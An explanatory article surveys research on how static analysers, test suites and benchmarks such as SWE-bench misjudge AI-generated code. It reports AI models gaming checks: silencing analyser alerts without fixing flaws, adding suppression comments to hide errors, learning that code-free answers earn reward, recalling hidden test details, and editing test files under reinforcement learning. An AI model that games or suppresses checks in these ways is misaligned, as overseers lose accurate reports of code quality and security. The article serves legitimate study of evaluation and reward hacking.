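On RiskyPy, they scored the results twice. One score was the share of programs that worked and triggered no alerts, and the other was the share that worked and that the independent judge considered secure. These are the results for DeepSeek:

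| Method | Works | Works, no alerts | Works, judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 10.0% | 52.5% |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 26.5% | 63.5% |
| Comment | 81.3% | 22.4% | 45.7% |
| Steering | 82.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 53.9% | 66.2% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 58.4% | 61.6% |

With Steering, the share of working programs without alerts rose by 47 points, but the share judged secure rose by only 12. Self-Refine raised the secure share by 11 points without an analyser, so much of the improvement may come simply from revising the code. Steering used far fewer output tokens, though, at 1.7 times as many as generating the code once, compared with 18.3 times for Self-Refine. With Comment, the analyser results improved, but fewer programs were both functional and secure.

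Testing these four analyser-guided methods on the three models gives twelve comparisons with unguided code. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all twelve, by 12.3 to 48.4 points. The judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two, both with DeepSeek. In seven of the other ten, the share of working, secure programs fell, so the benchmark's small size is unlikely to explain why those ten showed no significant gain. These counts exclude a fifth method, PromSec, which uses Bandit's verdict to steer rewrites without showing the model the report. PromSec broke so many of the Qwen models' programs that both scores fell.

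The count of two in twelve probably understates what current models can do with alerts. Eight of the comparisons used Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024, and for DeepSeek alone the count is two in four. The difference between the models was clearest when a fix required restructuring the code. When Steering interrupted DeepSeek over a call to `eval`, DeepSeek solved the problem in 21 of 33 cases and never broke a working program. Qwen2.5-72B solved it in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23 working programs. Qwen2.5-72B did better when the change was more mechanical. When swapping an unsafe XML parser for a safe one, it fixed slightly more programs than it broke.

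The two scores diverge for several reasons. About half of the flagged RiskyPy programs were already secure according to the judge, so clearing their alerts could not make them safer. Other programs lost their alerts but stopped working. With FDSP and Semgrep, for example, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's programs that triggered a Semgrep alert fell from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52.0% of its programs then had no alerts and did not work.

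Lunghi and colleagues label a third outcome "Silenced", in which the rule no longer fires and the program works but is still insecure. This happened in 8.6–12.1% of the cases on RiskyPy (a case is one program and one rule that had interrupted it). They warn that optimising against an analyser can make a vulnerability less visible without fixing it.

The "Silenced" label can cover both real fixes and concealed weaknesses, because the judge gives one verdict on the whole program. Suppose a program has an unsafe XML parser and also lets users read files they shouldn't. If the model replaces the parser but leaves the file access alone, it has fixed what the analyser reported, yet the case still counts as Silenced. A program that keeps the original weakness in a form the rule doesn't recognise gets the same label. The percentages are therefore an upper limit on concealed weaknesses, and someone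 would have to read the programs to find out how many there are.

### Obeying a wrong alert

Models can follow an alert even when it contradicts the specification. BaxBench's tests and attacks reach each application from outside its container, so the specification requires the server to accept outside connections. One of Semgrep's rules flags that setting because it can expose a server that should be private. Steering told the models to follow Semgrep's advice only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule had fired and the original program worked.

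The resulting applications were hard to attack because nobody could reach them. With DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of applications that the attacks compromised from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

Human developers often ignore frequent false alarms, which at least leaves working code unchanged. Models do not always act on alerts either. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program to fetch an address known only when it runs, and when Semgrep flagged this, DeepSeek kept the behaviour in 53.4% of cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them, since telling the model to ignore them was not enough. They tested models that wrote single files, not coding agents. An agent might notice the mistake if it tried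 to connect to its own server from outside.

Their results leave open whether a better analyser would help more. They tested on three benchmarks, all in Python, and could not use CodeQL because it is too slow to run after every line. The measured gains and losses come from few of Semgrep's 225 rules, since only 11 ever interrupted Steering and only six did so at least ten times for any one model.

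### Analysers as a training signal

Developers can also use an analyser to train a model. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), for example, lowers the reward when code passes its tests but triggers serious findings from Bandit. A model trained this way learns to avoid the analyser's findings, but its code may not be safer.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a crude form of this problem. Liu and colleagues used Amazon's analyser CodeGuru to check whether code was secure, and gave each response either full reward or none. The models learned that a response without any code always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues then reserved the full reward for responses that contained secure code, and gave refusals without code a reward of 0.8 because the models also had to learn to turn down malicious requests. Responses without code no longer earn the full reward, but insecure code that CodeGuru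 passes still does.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that apparent progress on security may not match results on held-out tests of function and security, both when a model repeatedly repairs its code and when it is trained by reinforcement learning. The paper proposes a checker called FALCON, which generates attacks, runs them against the code and judges the recorded behaviour. Used as a training reward, FALCON improved held-out results both alone and combined with static analysis. These results fit a limited role for analysers, whose alerts contribute to the reward but cannot provide the evidence that comes from running the code.

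### Turning the warning off

A generator can also satisfy an analyser without changing what the program does, because most analysers let programmers add a comment that suppresses a warning on a particular line. Such comments have legitimate uses. *Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from real Python code in which a programmer redefined the standard output on purpose and suppressed the warning about it.

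Some coding agents add these comments by design. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) first classifies each SonarQube warning as genuine or not, then fixes the genuine ones and suppresses the rest. It is instructed to prefer a comment on a single line to an annotation on a whole method or class, because the annotation could also hide warnings about code added later. But the line comment switches off every SonarQube warning on that line, including any genuine ones. The method's safety therefore depends on how well the agent classifies warnings.

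The agents in *AgenticTyper* (2026) add type information to old JavaScript projects. When they can't resolve an error without changing how the program behaves, they suppress it with a comment. If the error looks like a real bug, the comment marks it for human review. Suppressing an error this way leaves a record of the unsolved problem, which is useful only if somebody reads it. After every edit, the system compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent if the program has changed.

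An agent could also add a suppression comment just to hide an error. According to the documentation for thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter*, AI coding assistants do this frequently. The tool looks for these comments and requires a written justification, approved by a human, for each one. The documentation gives no counts, and thai-lint's makers have a reason to stress the problem their tool addresses.

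In *Latest version adds ignores on save*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that a September 2025 version added an ignore comment whenever they saved a file with an unused variable. This is one person's experience, and because the comments appeared on saving, an editor setting may have added them rather than a model. Neither source shows how often agents suppress warnings without being asked, or how many of the suppressed warnings were genuine.

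A score based on alerts treats a suppressed warning the same as a fixed one, because both disappear from an ordinary report. Many analysers have an option to ignore suppression comments. Running the tool with and without this option would show how many warnings the generator had suppressed, and a reviewer could then check whether each one was a false alarm.

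## How often is code that passes its tests still wrong?

Lunghi and colleagues could measure what Bandit and Semgrep missed because they had tests and attacks to compare the alerts with. But tests miss errors too. To find out how many, researchers take programs that passed a benchmark's tests and check them again, either with more tests or against a human-written solution. The generators in these studies did not see the tests while writing the code, so most of the errors are ordinary mistakes, not attempts to game the tests.

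### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of this work concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each task pairs a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change that developers made to resolve it. The generator gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it writes a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the patched project:

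- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed free of serious problems. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

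The developers who wrote the tests mostly wanted to confirm that their own fix worked. They had no reason to write tests that separate every correct patch from every wrong one, so a suite can reject a correct patch or accept a wrong one.

### What more tests revealed

An earlier study, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), used a simpler benchmark, HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. Its tool, EvalPlus, raised that average to 764. EvalPlus prompts ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem and then makes many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The oracle is a reference solution, and a generated program counts as wrong if its output differs from the reference solution's for any valid input.

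With the extra tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed the original tests was wrong. In one case, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that returns the elements two lists share, in sorted order. Its function sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. It passed HumanEval's own tests because the elements happened to come out in the right order for those inputs.

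Liu, Xia and colleagues also rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions and found defects in 18 of the originals. One was supposed to validate dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets. None of HumanEval's tests exposed the mistake.

Choosing the right tests mattered more than having hundreds of them. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a reduced suite, almost as low as on the full one. The reduced suite averaged 16 tests per problem, selected partly because they had caught errors in other models' programs.

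### Accepted patches, examined again

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to SWE-bench Verified and to SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. A language model wrote extra tests for each task, and the researchers ran them on the developers' fix and on generated patches that SWE-bench had accepted. When a generated patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, two of the researchers read the tests and patches to decide whether the original suite was too weak.

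One task concerned PolyFit, a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to a set of points. The issue asked for PolyFit to handle missing data. SWE-bench accepted a patch from an IBM agent that began roughly like this:

```python
x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("lengths differ")
```

The patch removes missing values from x and y separately, then stops with an error if one list is now longer than the other. The original suite tried only data with gaps in both x and y. With four points, the patch behaves as follows:

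| Missing values | Values left in x and y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x and y of the same point | 3 and 3 | Correct curve |
| x of one point | 3 and 4 | Error |
| x of one point, y of another | 3 and 3 | Possibly a wrong curve, with no error |

The patch failed the new test, in which only x had missing values. The last row follows from the code if the fitting step pairs values by position, because some x values would then be paired with the wrong y values.

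The extra tests revealed weak test suites in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks, where 92 of 584 accepted patches (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, 23 tasks had weak suites, and 170 of their 599 accepted patches (28.4%) were wrong. These percentages cover only the tasks with weak suites, so they overstate the error rate the extra tests would find across each full benchmark.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in SWE-bench's grading software, which extracts test results from a log by matching text patterns. It sometimes recorded other messages as test names, so some real tests never counted towards the verdict. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, some of which the new tests also caught.

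Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three coding tools. They first ran each project's full test suite on these patches. SWE-bench runs only the test files the developers changed with their fix, so it can miss code that a patch breaks elsewhere. On average, 7.8% of each tool's accepted patches failed a test that the developers' fix passed. One failing patch changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an older format, apparently in a way that no longer matched the existing decoder.

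Wang and colleagues then used their own tool, PatchDiff, in which a language model compares a generated patch with the developers' fix and tries to write a test that only one of them passes. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions to filter out unstable results. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches. The researchers read 77 of these patches and judged 22 to be certainly wrong, half of them because they damaged something unrelated to the issue. From this sample, they estimated that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, inflating the patch-generating tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

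A larger study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found a higher rate. It examined 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which SWE-bench Verified had accepted. The researchers first added tests for code that a fix affected but the existing tests never ran. Then they had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

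| Study | Accepted programs | Evidence of error | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Xia and colleagues | GPT-4's solutions to HumanEval | Output differs from a reference solution | 14% |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584 patches for 26 weakly tested tasks | Fails a new test | 16% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 patches from three tools | Fails the project's full test suite | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 patches | Tests plus reading of a sample | 11% (estimate) |
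| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 patches from 30 agents | Fails a strengthened suite | 20% |

### When is a different patch a wrong patch?

Part of the spread comes from how each study treats a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix. Of the 77 patches they read, Wang and colleagues judged only four correct and left 51 undecided. Many issues are too vague to tell which behaviour is right. If all 51 were wrong, at least 28% of the accepted patches would contain errors, rather than 11%.

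Tests can hide this uncertainty because they always report a pass or a fail. Yu, Cao and colleagues give an example from Django, where an issue asked for the database password to be passed to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, and the developers' fix converted the password to text first. The original tests used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches fail a new test that uses a numeric password. Calling them wrong assumes that a numeric password is a legitimate setting, but Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention one.

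The researchers tried to avoid rejecting correct patches that differed from the developers' fix. Three language models voted on whether each plausible patch was equivalent to that fix, and the researchers loosened any new test that rejected an equivalent patch. The 20% figure still depends on those votes. In all of these studies, tests and researchers judged the patches, rather than the projects' maintainers, who may turn down a patch that works.

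### Tests that reject correct code

In another Django task, the issue was a request to stop a form's date field from crashing when someone submitted an extremely large number as the year. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that SWE-bench's test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the field already returns what the user typed, so a developer could reasonably do the same here, which would stop the crash but fail the test.

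OpenAI found many flawed tests when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the task left open. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the task never described.

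For example, one task was to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any of those tests can run. In another task, the developers had fixed three issues with one change, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

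The 59.4% is not a rate for the whole benchmark, since tasks that a strong model keeps failing are the most likely to have overly strict tests. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The audit also left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, which probably have most of the tests that accept wrong code.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. In July it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark. An automated filter first marked 286 tasks as suspect. Agents then investigated these tasks under a researcher's supervision and identified 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Experienced engineers, working five to a task, identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are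 broken.

Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests, some had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and others had descriptions that were misleading or omitted a requirement. The engineers saw weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so even the estimate of how often wrong patches are accepted depends on who reviews the tests.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a September 2026 revision of the benchmark, starts from problems that people had already reported publicly. Aggarwal and Hu say it collects 119 tasks with such problems and revises 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow.

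Expert review is expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu tried to detect overly strict tests automatically. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that would fail the tests. They flagged a task only if both models answered yes. On tasks with known answers, this flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro, but Aggarwal and Hu had no sound Pro tasks on which to measure false alarms.

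The researchers checked these flags by having a language model loosen the suspect tests in SWE-bench Verified. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, all from the 30 leading submissions, and 61% passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because a looser test can also let errors through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

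If every newly passing patch were correct, each leading submission would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. The stronger tests from Yu, Cao and colleagues lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. The two kinds of error may therefore largely cancel out in a total score, much as Semgrep's misses and false alarms did in the study by Firouzi and Ghafari. This doesn't help someone deciding whether to use a particular patch, because the tests may still have wrongly passed or failed it.

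### Why strict tests reward guessing

If a test insists on a detail that the specification leaves open, solving the problem is not enough to pass. The generator also has to match the detail. Here are two imaginary generators, with invented figures, on tasks of this kind:

| | Solves the problem | Correct solutions that match the detail | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
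| Generator B | 70% | 60% | 42% |

Generator B scores higher even though its code is wrong three times as often. Anyone choosing by score would pick the generator that is better at predicting what the test checks.

Aggarwal and Hu note that a generator can match such a detail by guessing, by inferring it from the surrounding code or by recalling it from training. Inference is often a useful skill, since good developers also follow a project's conventions. Four of the tasks counted as sound in their validation data had tests that required a particular arbitrary choice, such as the order of a list. Nearly all the leading submissions passed those tasks, so agents seem to share many habits with the people who write tests.

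Recalling a known fix is less useful outside the benchmark. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a new Django parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its working notes, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1 and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Agents can sometimes also find the answer in a project's history.

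The scores on SWE-bench Pro support the same conclusion. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain many of those passes but not all. Tasks that the model passed despite some other main flaw make up at least 5% of the benchmark by the engineers' figures, and at least 3.6% by the agents' figures. The model may have passed these through a lucky choice, a sensible inference or a remembered answer.

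### Code that works but is not secure

A suite can also test the behaviour it covers well and leave out security entirely. Some benchmarks measure what such suites miss by running functional and security tests on the same program. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built one called SusVibes from vulnerabilities that developers had found and fixed in open-source Python projects. They removed the vulnerable feature from each project and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the weakness. The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness.

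For each task, the original vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, while the developers' repaired version had to pass both. The researchers also reviewed every security test by hand and rewrote those that depended on the details of the developers' repair, so the tests should reject fewer secure programs.

These are the results for four models running in SWE-agent, an open-source agent framework. The last column is calculated from the other two.

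| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure among working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 64% |

Claude 4 Sonnet produced far more working solutions than Gemini 3 Pro but slightly fewer secure ones, so ranking the models by functional tests alone would be misleading.

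In one task, the agent had to write Django's function for verifying a password. The secure version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answer and passed the functional tests, but an attacker who measured the response times could work out which usernames exist.

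SusVibes cannot show that agents write less secure code than people do, because its tasks come from features that a human programmer got wrong. The original human versions would all fail the security tests. The models it tested also date from 2025. In more recent BaxBench results from Lunghi and colleagues, about 41% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's working applications were insecure. The share is smaller than in SusVibes, but the two benchmarks use different tasks and test for different weaknesses, so the difference isn't evidence that models have improved.

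Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a warning would help. The standard prompt already included a general security reminder. When they told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, a gain of about six tasks out of 186. When the model had to choose the likely weaknesses itself from a list, 14.5% of solutions worked and were secure, but the share that worked, whether secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Some solutions became secure, but others that had worked and been secure stopped working, possibly because the agent focused on security and neglected other requirements.

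## Why does a passed check mean less once the generator is selected for passing it?

The generators in the SWE-bench studies did not see the tests, but many systems use tests to select code. Some keep whichever candidate passes, and others train the generator on whether its code passes. Both practices can raise the share of passing code that is wrong, because they let through more code from hard tasks, where few candidates are correct, and because they can favour errors the tests don't detect.

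### The share of passing code that is wrong

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct and r the suite's recall, the share of wrong candidates that it catches. If the suite accepts every correct program, the share of passing code that is wrong is

(1 − p)(1 − r) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

The numerator is the share of candidates that are wrong but pass, and the denominator is the share that pass at all. Here are four invented cases, each with 1,000 candidates:

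| Case | Correct (p) | Recall (r) | Correct and passing | Wrong and passing | Wrong among passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 70% | 90% | 700 | 30 | 4% |
| Hard task | 5% | 90% | 50 | 95 | 66% |
| Shifted errors | 70% | 20% | 700 | 240 | 26% |
| Hard task and shifted errors | 5% | 20% | 50 | 760 | 94% |

On the hard task, the suite still catches nine in ten wrong programs, but there are 950 wrong programs instead of 300, and the 95 it misses outnumber the 50 correct ones. With shifted errors, the generator is as accurate as on the ordinary task and the suite is the same, but most of the errors are in behaviour that the suite doesn't test.

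The two problems need different remedies. A more accurate generator would help on the hard task. So would more tests like the existing ones, but they would do little against errors that this kind of test is bad at finding. A developer can't tell from the pass rate which problem they have. To find out, they would need a stronger oracle, such as held-out tests, to identify all the wrong programs, and then work out what share of them the original suite had caught. If that share falls as training goes on, the errors are shifting towards ones the suite misses.

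### Trying again until something passes

Generating candidates until one passes leaves the generator unchanged, so on any one task the share of passing code that is wrong stays the same however many attempts it makes. What grows is the chance of submitting something. For independent attempts, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a correct program after N of them as

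(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the chance that an attempt passes and a is the chance that it passes and is also correct. The second factor approaches 1 as the attempts accumulate, so a/s is a ceiling that no number of attempts can break. For the hard task, a is 5% and s is 14.5%, which puts the ceiling at 34%.

| Attempts | Nothing passes | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted |
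|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 21% | 27% | 52% |
| 30 | 1% | 34% | 65% |

After one attempt, the developer usually has no program that passes and knows that the task is unsolved. After 30 attempts, they nearly always have a program that passes, but it is wrong about two times in three.

When tasks differ in difficulty, retrying also raises the overall share of passing code that is wrong. Suppose half the tasks are like the ordinary one and half like the hard one. With one attempt per task, 14% of passing programs are wrong. With up to ten attempts, 31% are wrong, because most of the additional passes come from hard tasks.

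Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this limit on HumanEval in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They generated at least 200 programs per task with each model, kept those that passed the original tests, and checked them against EvalPlus's larger suite. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and for some of these models even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct submission as a gain and a wrong one as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong submission was large enough, it was sometimes better not to use a weak model at all. The models are now old, but the limit applies to any generator whose wrong programs sometimes pass.

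Iyengar reports that on three programming benchmarks, wrong programs from more capable generators passed the tests more often. This doesn't contradict the result from Stroebl and colleagues, because Iyengar measured how many wrong programs pass, while they measured how many passing programs are wrong. Suppose 80% of a strong generator's programs are correct and the test suite catches 70% of the wrong ones (its recall). Then about 7% of the programs that pass are wrong. For a weak generator with 30% correct and a recall of 90%, the figure is about 19%. Recall can therefore fall simply because a better generator no longer makes the mistakes that are easy to catch, so a fall during training does not by itself prove that the generator is gaming the tests.

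### Repair by deletion

Well before language models wrote much code, researchers had seen the results of searching for code that passes a test suite. In automated program repair, a tool starts with a program that fails at least one test, tries many small changes, and keeps a version that passes the whole suite. The developers of GenProg, a prominent tool of this kind, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

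Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no patch gave the right output even on the suite's own inputs. Some test scripts had checked only that the program reported a normal exit, not its output. Of the 18 bugs with a patch that did give the right output on those inputs, GenProg had a correct patch for only two. Its patches for the other 16 (89%) were wrong.

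Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting one piece of functionality. An invented example shows how a deletion can pass:

```python
def save(record):
    if record.attachment:
        upload(record.attachment)
    write(record)
```

Suppose `upload` crashes on empty files, and the failing test saves a record with an empty attachment. Deleting the `if` block stops the crash. If no other test checks that attachments arrive, the whole suite passes even though the program silently discards every attachment. Some of the real patches removed critical checks or introduced buffer overflows.

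Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that does little except remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 of the bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. They also added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches, and when they ran GenProg again, it found no patches. One likely reason is that the changes GenProg could make rarely included a correct repair. In the formula, p was close to zero, so a better test suite could remove wrong patches but not supply correct ones.

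GenProg had no model of the tests and favoured patches only for passing more of them. This kind of failure can therefore occur even when the generator doesn't understand the check or intend to deceive anyone.

### Which proxies are hackable?

A patch that deletes a feature can pass more tests than an honest repair with a small mistake in it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this kind of reversal into a definition. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy that stands in for it. A policy is a way of behaving, and J is the total reward it can expect. The pair of rewards is hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

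J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

In other words, the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. The three leap-year tests are hackable in this sense, as two functions show:

| Function | Tests passed | Years right, 2000–2399 |
|---|---|---|
| List of 2000 and 2024 | 3 of 3 | 305 of 400 |
| Divisible by 4, but never a century year | 2 of 3 | 399 of 400 |

The second function is wrong only for 2000 in those four centuries, but 2000 happens to be one of the tests.

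A proxy can omit something without becoming hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much.

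Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy for attic and bedroom, cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on average, while always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing. The true reward reverses that ranking, with scores of 0.5 and 1 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A language model samples its output at random, so this is the more relevant case for generated code.

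"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor scores them all the same. However, the proof constructs this proxy from the true reward, which a developer with only a test suite does not have.

A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. A single reversed pair meets the definition, even if no training process would ever reach it, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict.

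### Can a generator overfit any fixed testing strategy?

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) claims that "for any fixed testing strategy, a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to it". De Moura has a stake in this claim because he created Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and argues that proofs are a stronger alternative to tests. His example is a C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks. The compiler can build a working Linux system, but de Moura says it contains hard-coded values that satisfy its tests. He concedes that property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs, would probably have caught this.

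If "fixed" means that the generator has every input and expected answer in advance, the claim is almost trivially true. A program can store the answers, as the list of 2000 and 2024 does, and behave in any way on other inputs. The exception is a suite that covers every possible input, such as the 199 tests for the years from 1901 to 2099, because a program that stores all 199 answers is correct.

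A testing procedure can stay fixed while its inputs change. For example, a tester can wait until the generator has submitted its code, then draw 1,000 inputs at random. Storing answers no longer helps, because nobody knows the inputs beforehand. A program with error rate ε passes k random tests with probability (1 − ε)^k, so it needs an error rate below about 0.07% to have an even chance of passing all 1,000. The generator can still overfit, but only with errors on inputs that the tester rarely draws. Such errors may matter a great deal for security, since attackers choose their inputs.

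New inputs also don't fix a weak oracle. In the SusVibes study, Claude 4 Sonnet's password function returned the right answers but leaked information through its response time, and a test that checks only the answers would pass it on any input. The whole argument also depends on the code under test being unable to interfere with the software that runs the tests.

"Fixed" also excludes checks that change, as when a tester studies each wrong program and writes new tests against it, or a developer trains a checker alongside the generator. Both approaches still have the problem to some degree, because each version of the check stays fixed while the generator trains against it. The updates help only if they keep pace with the generator.

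The words "sufficiently adversarial" make the claim hard to refute, because de Moura could say that any generator that doesn't overfit was not adversarial enough. Evidence can settle whether ordinary training produces one that is adversarial enough.

### From filtering to training

Training changes the generator itself. Suppose a developer trains the model to imitate the 145 passing programs from the hard task. If the model reproduces this mixture exactly, all its programs will pass, but only 34% will be correct, and the suite's recall will have fallen from 90% to zero. Training will have shifted the model's errors to ones the suite misses, even though nobody intended the model to evade it.

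The code has still improved, from 5% correct to 34%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition of hacking from Laidlaw and colleagues that accounts for such improvement. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy, so imitating the 145 programs is not hacking under this definition.

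Reinforcement learning can have worse effects than imitation because it makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. An honest attempt at the hard task passes 14.5% of the time. Special-casing the visible tests passes almost every time, so a model that discovers this receives about seven times as much reward.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment where they could measure both the proxy reward and the true reward exactly. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both files. The proxy reward is whether the test passes. The true reward, which they kept out of training, is whether the expression solves the original problem.

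When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the real task, though the same loophole was open to them. Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with the resistant models, but first trained them on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, so hacks that passed stayed in and made up about 1.2% of the set. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in more than 96% of cases in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and some smaller models hacked only modestly.

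As hacking spread, the true reward stalled or fell, and the hacking carried over to other coding benchmarks such as HumanEval. The experiment shows that a small amount of hacking that gets through one stage of selection can become the main behaviour at the next. The size of the loophole alone is a poor predictor of the outcome, because models with the same reward and the same loophole ended up behaving very differently.

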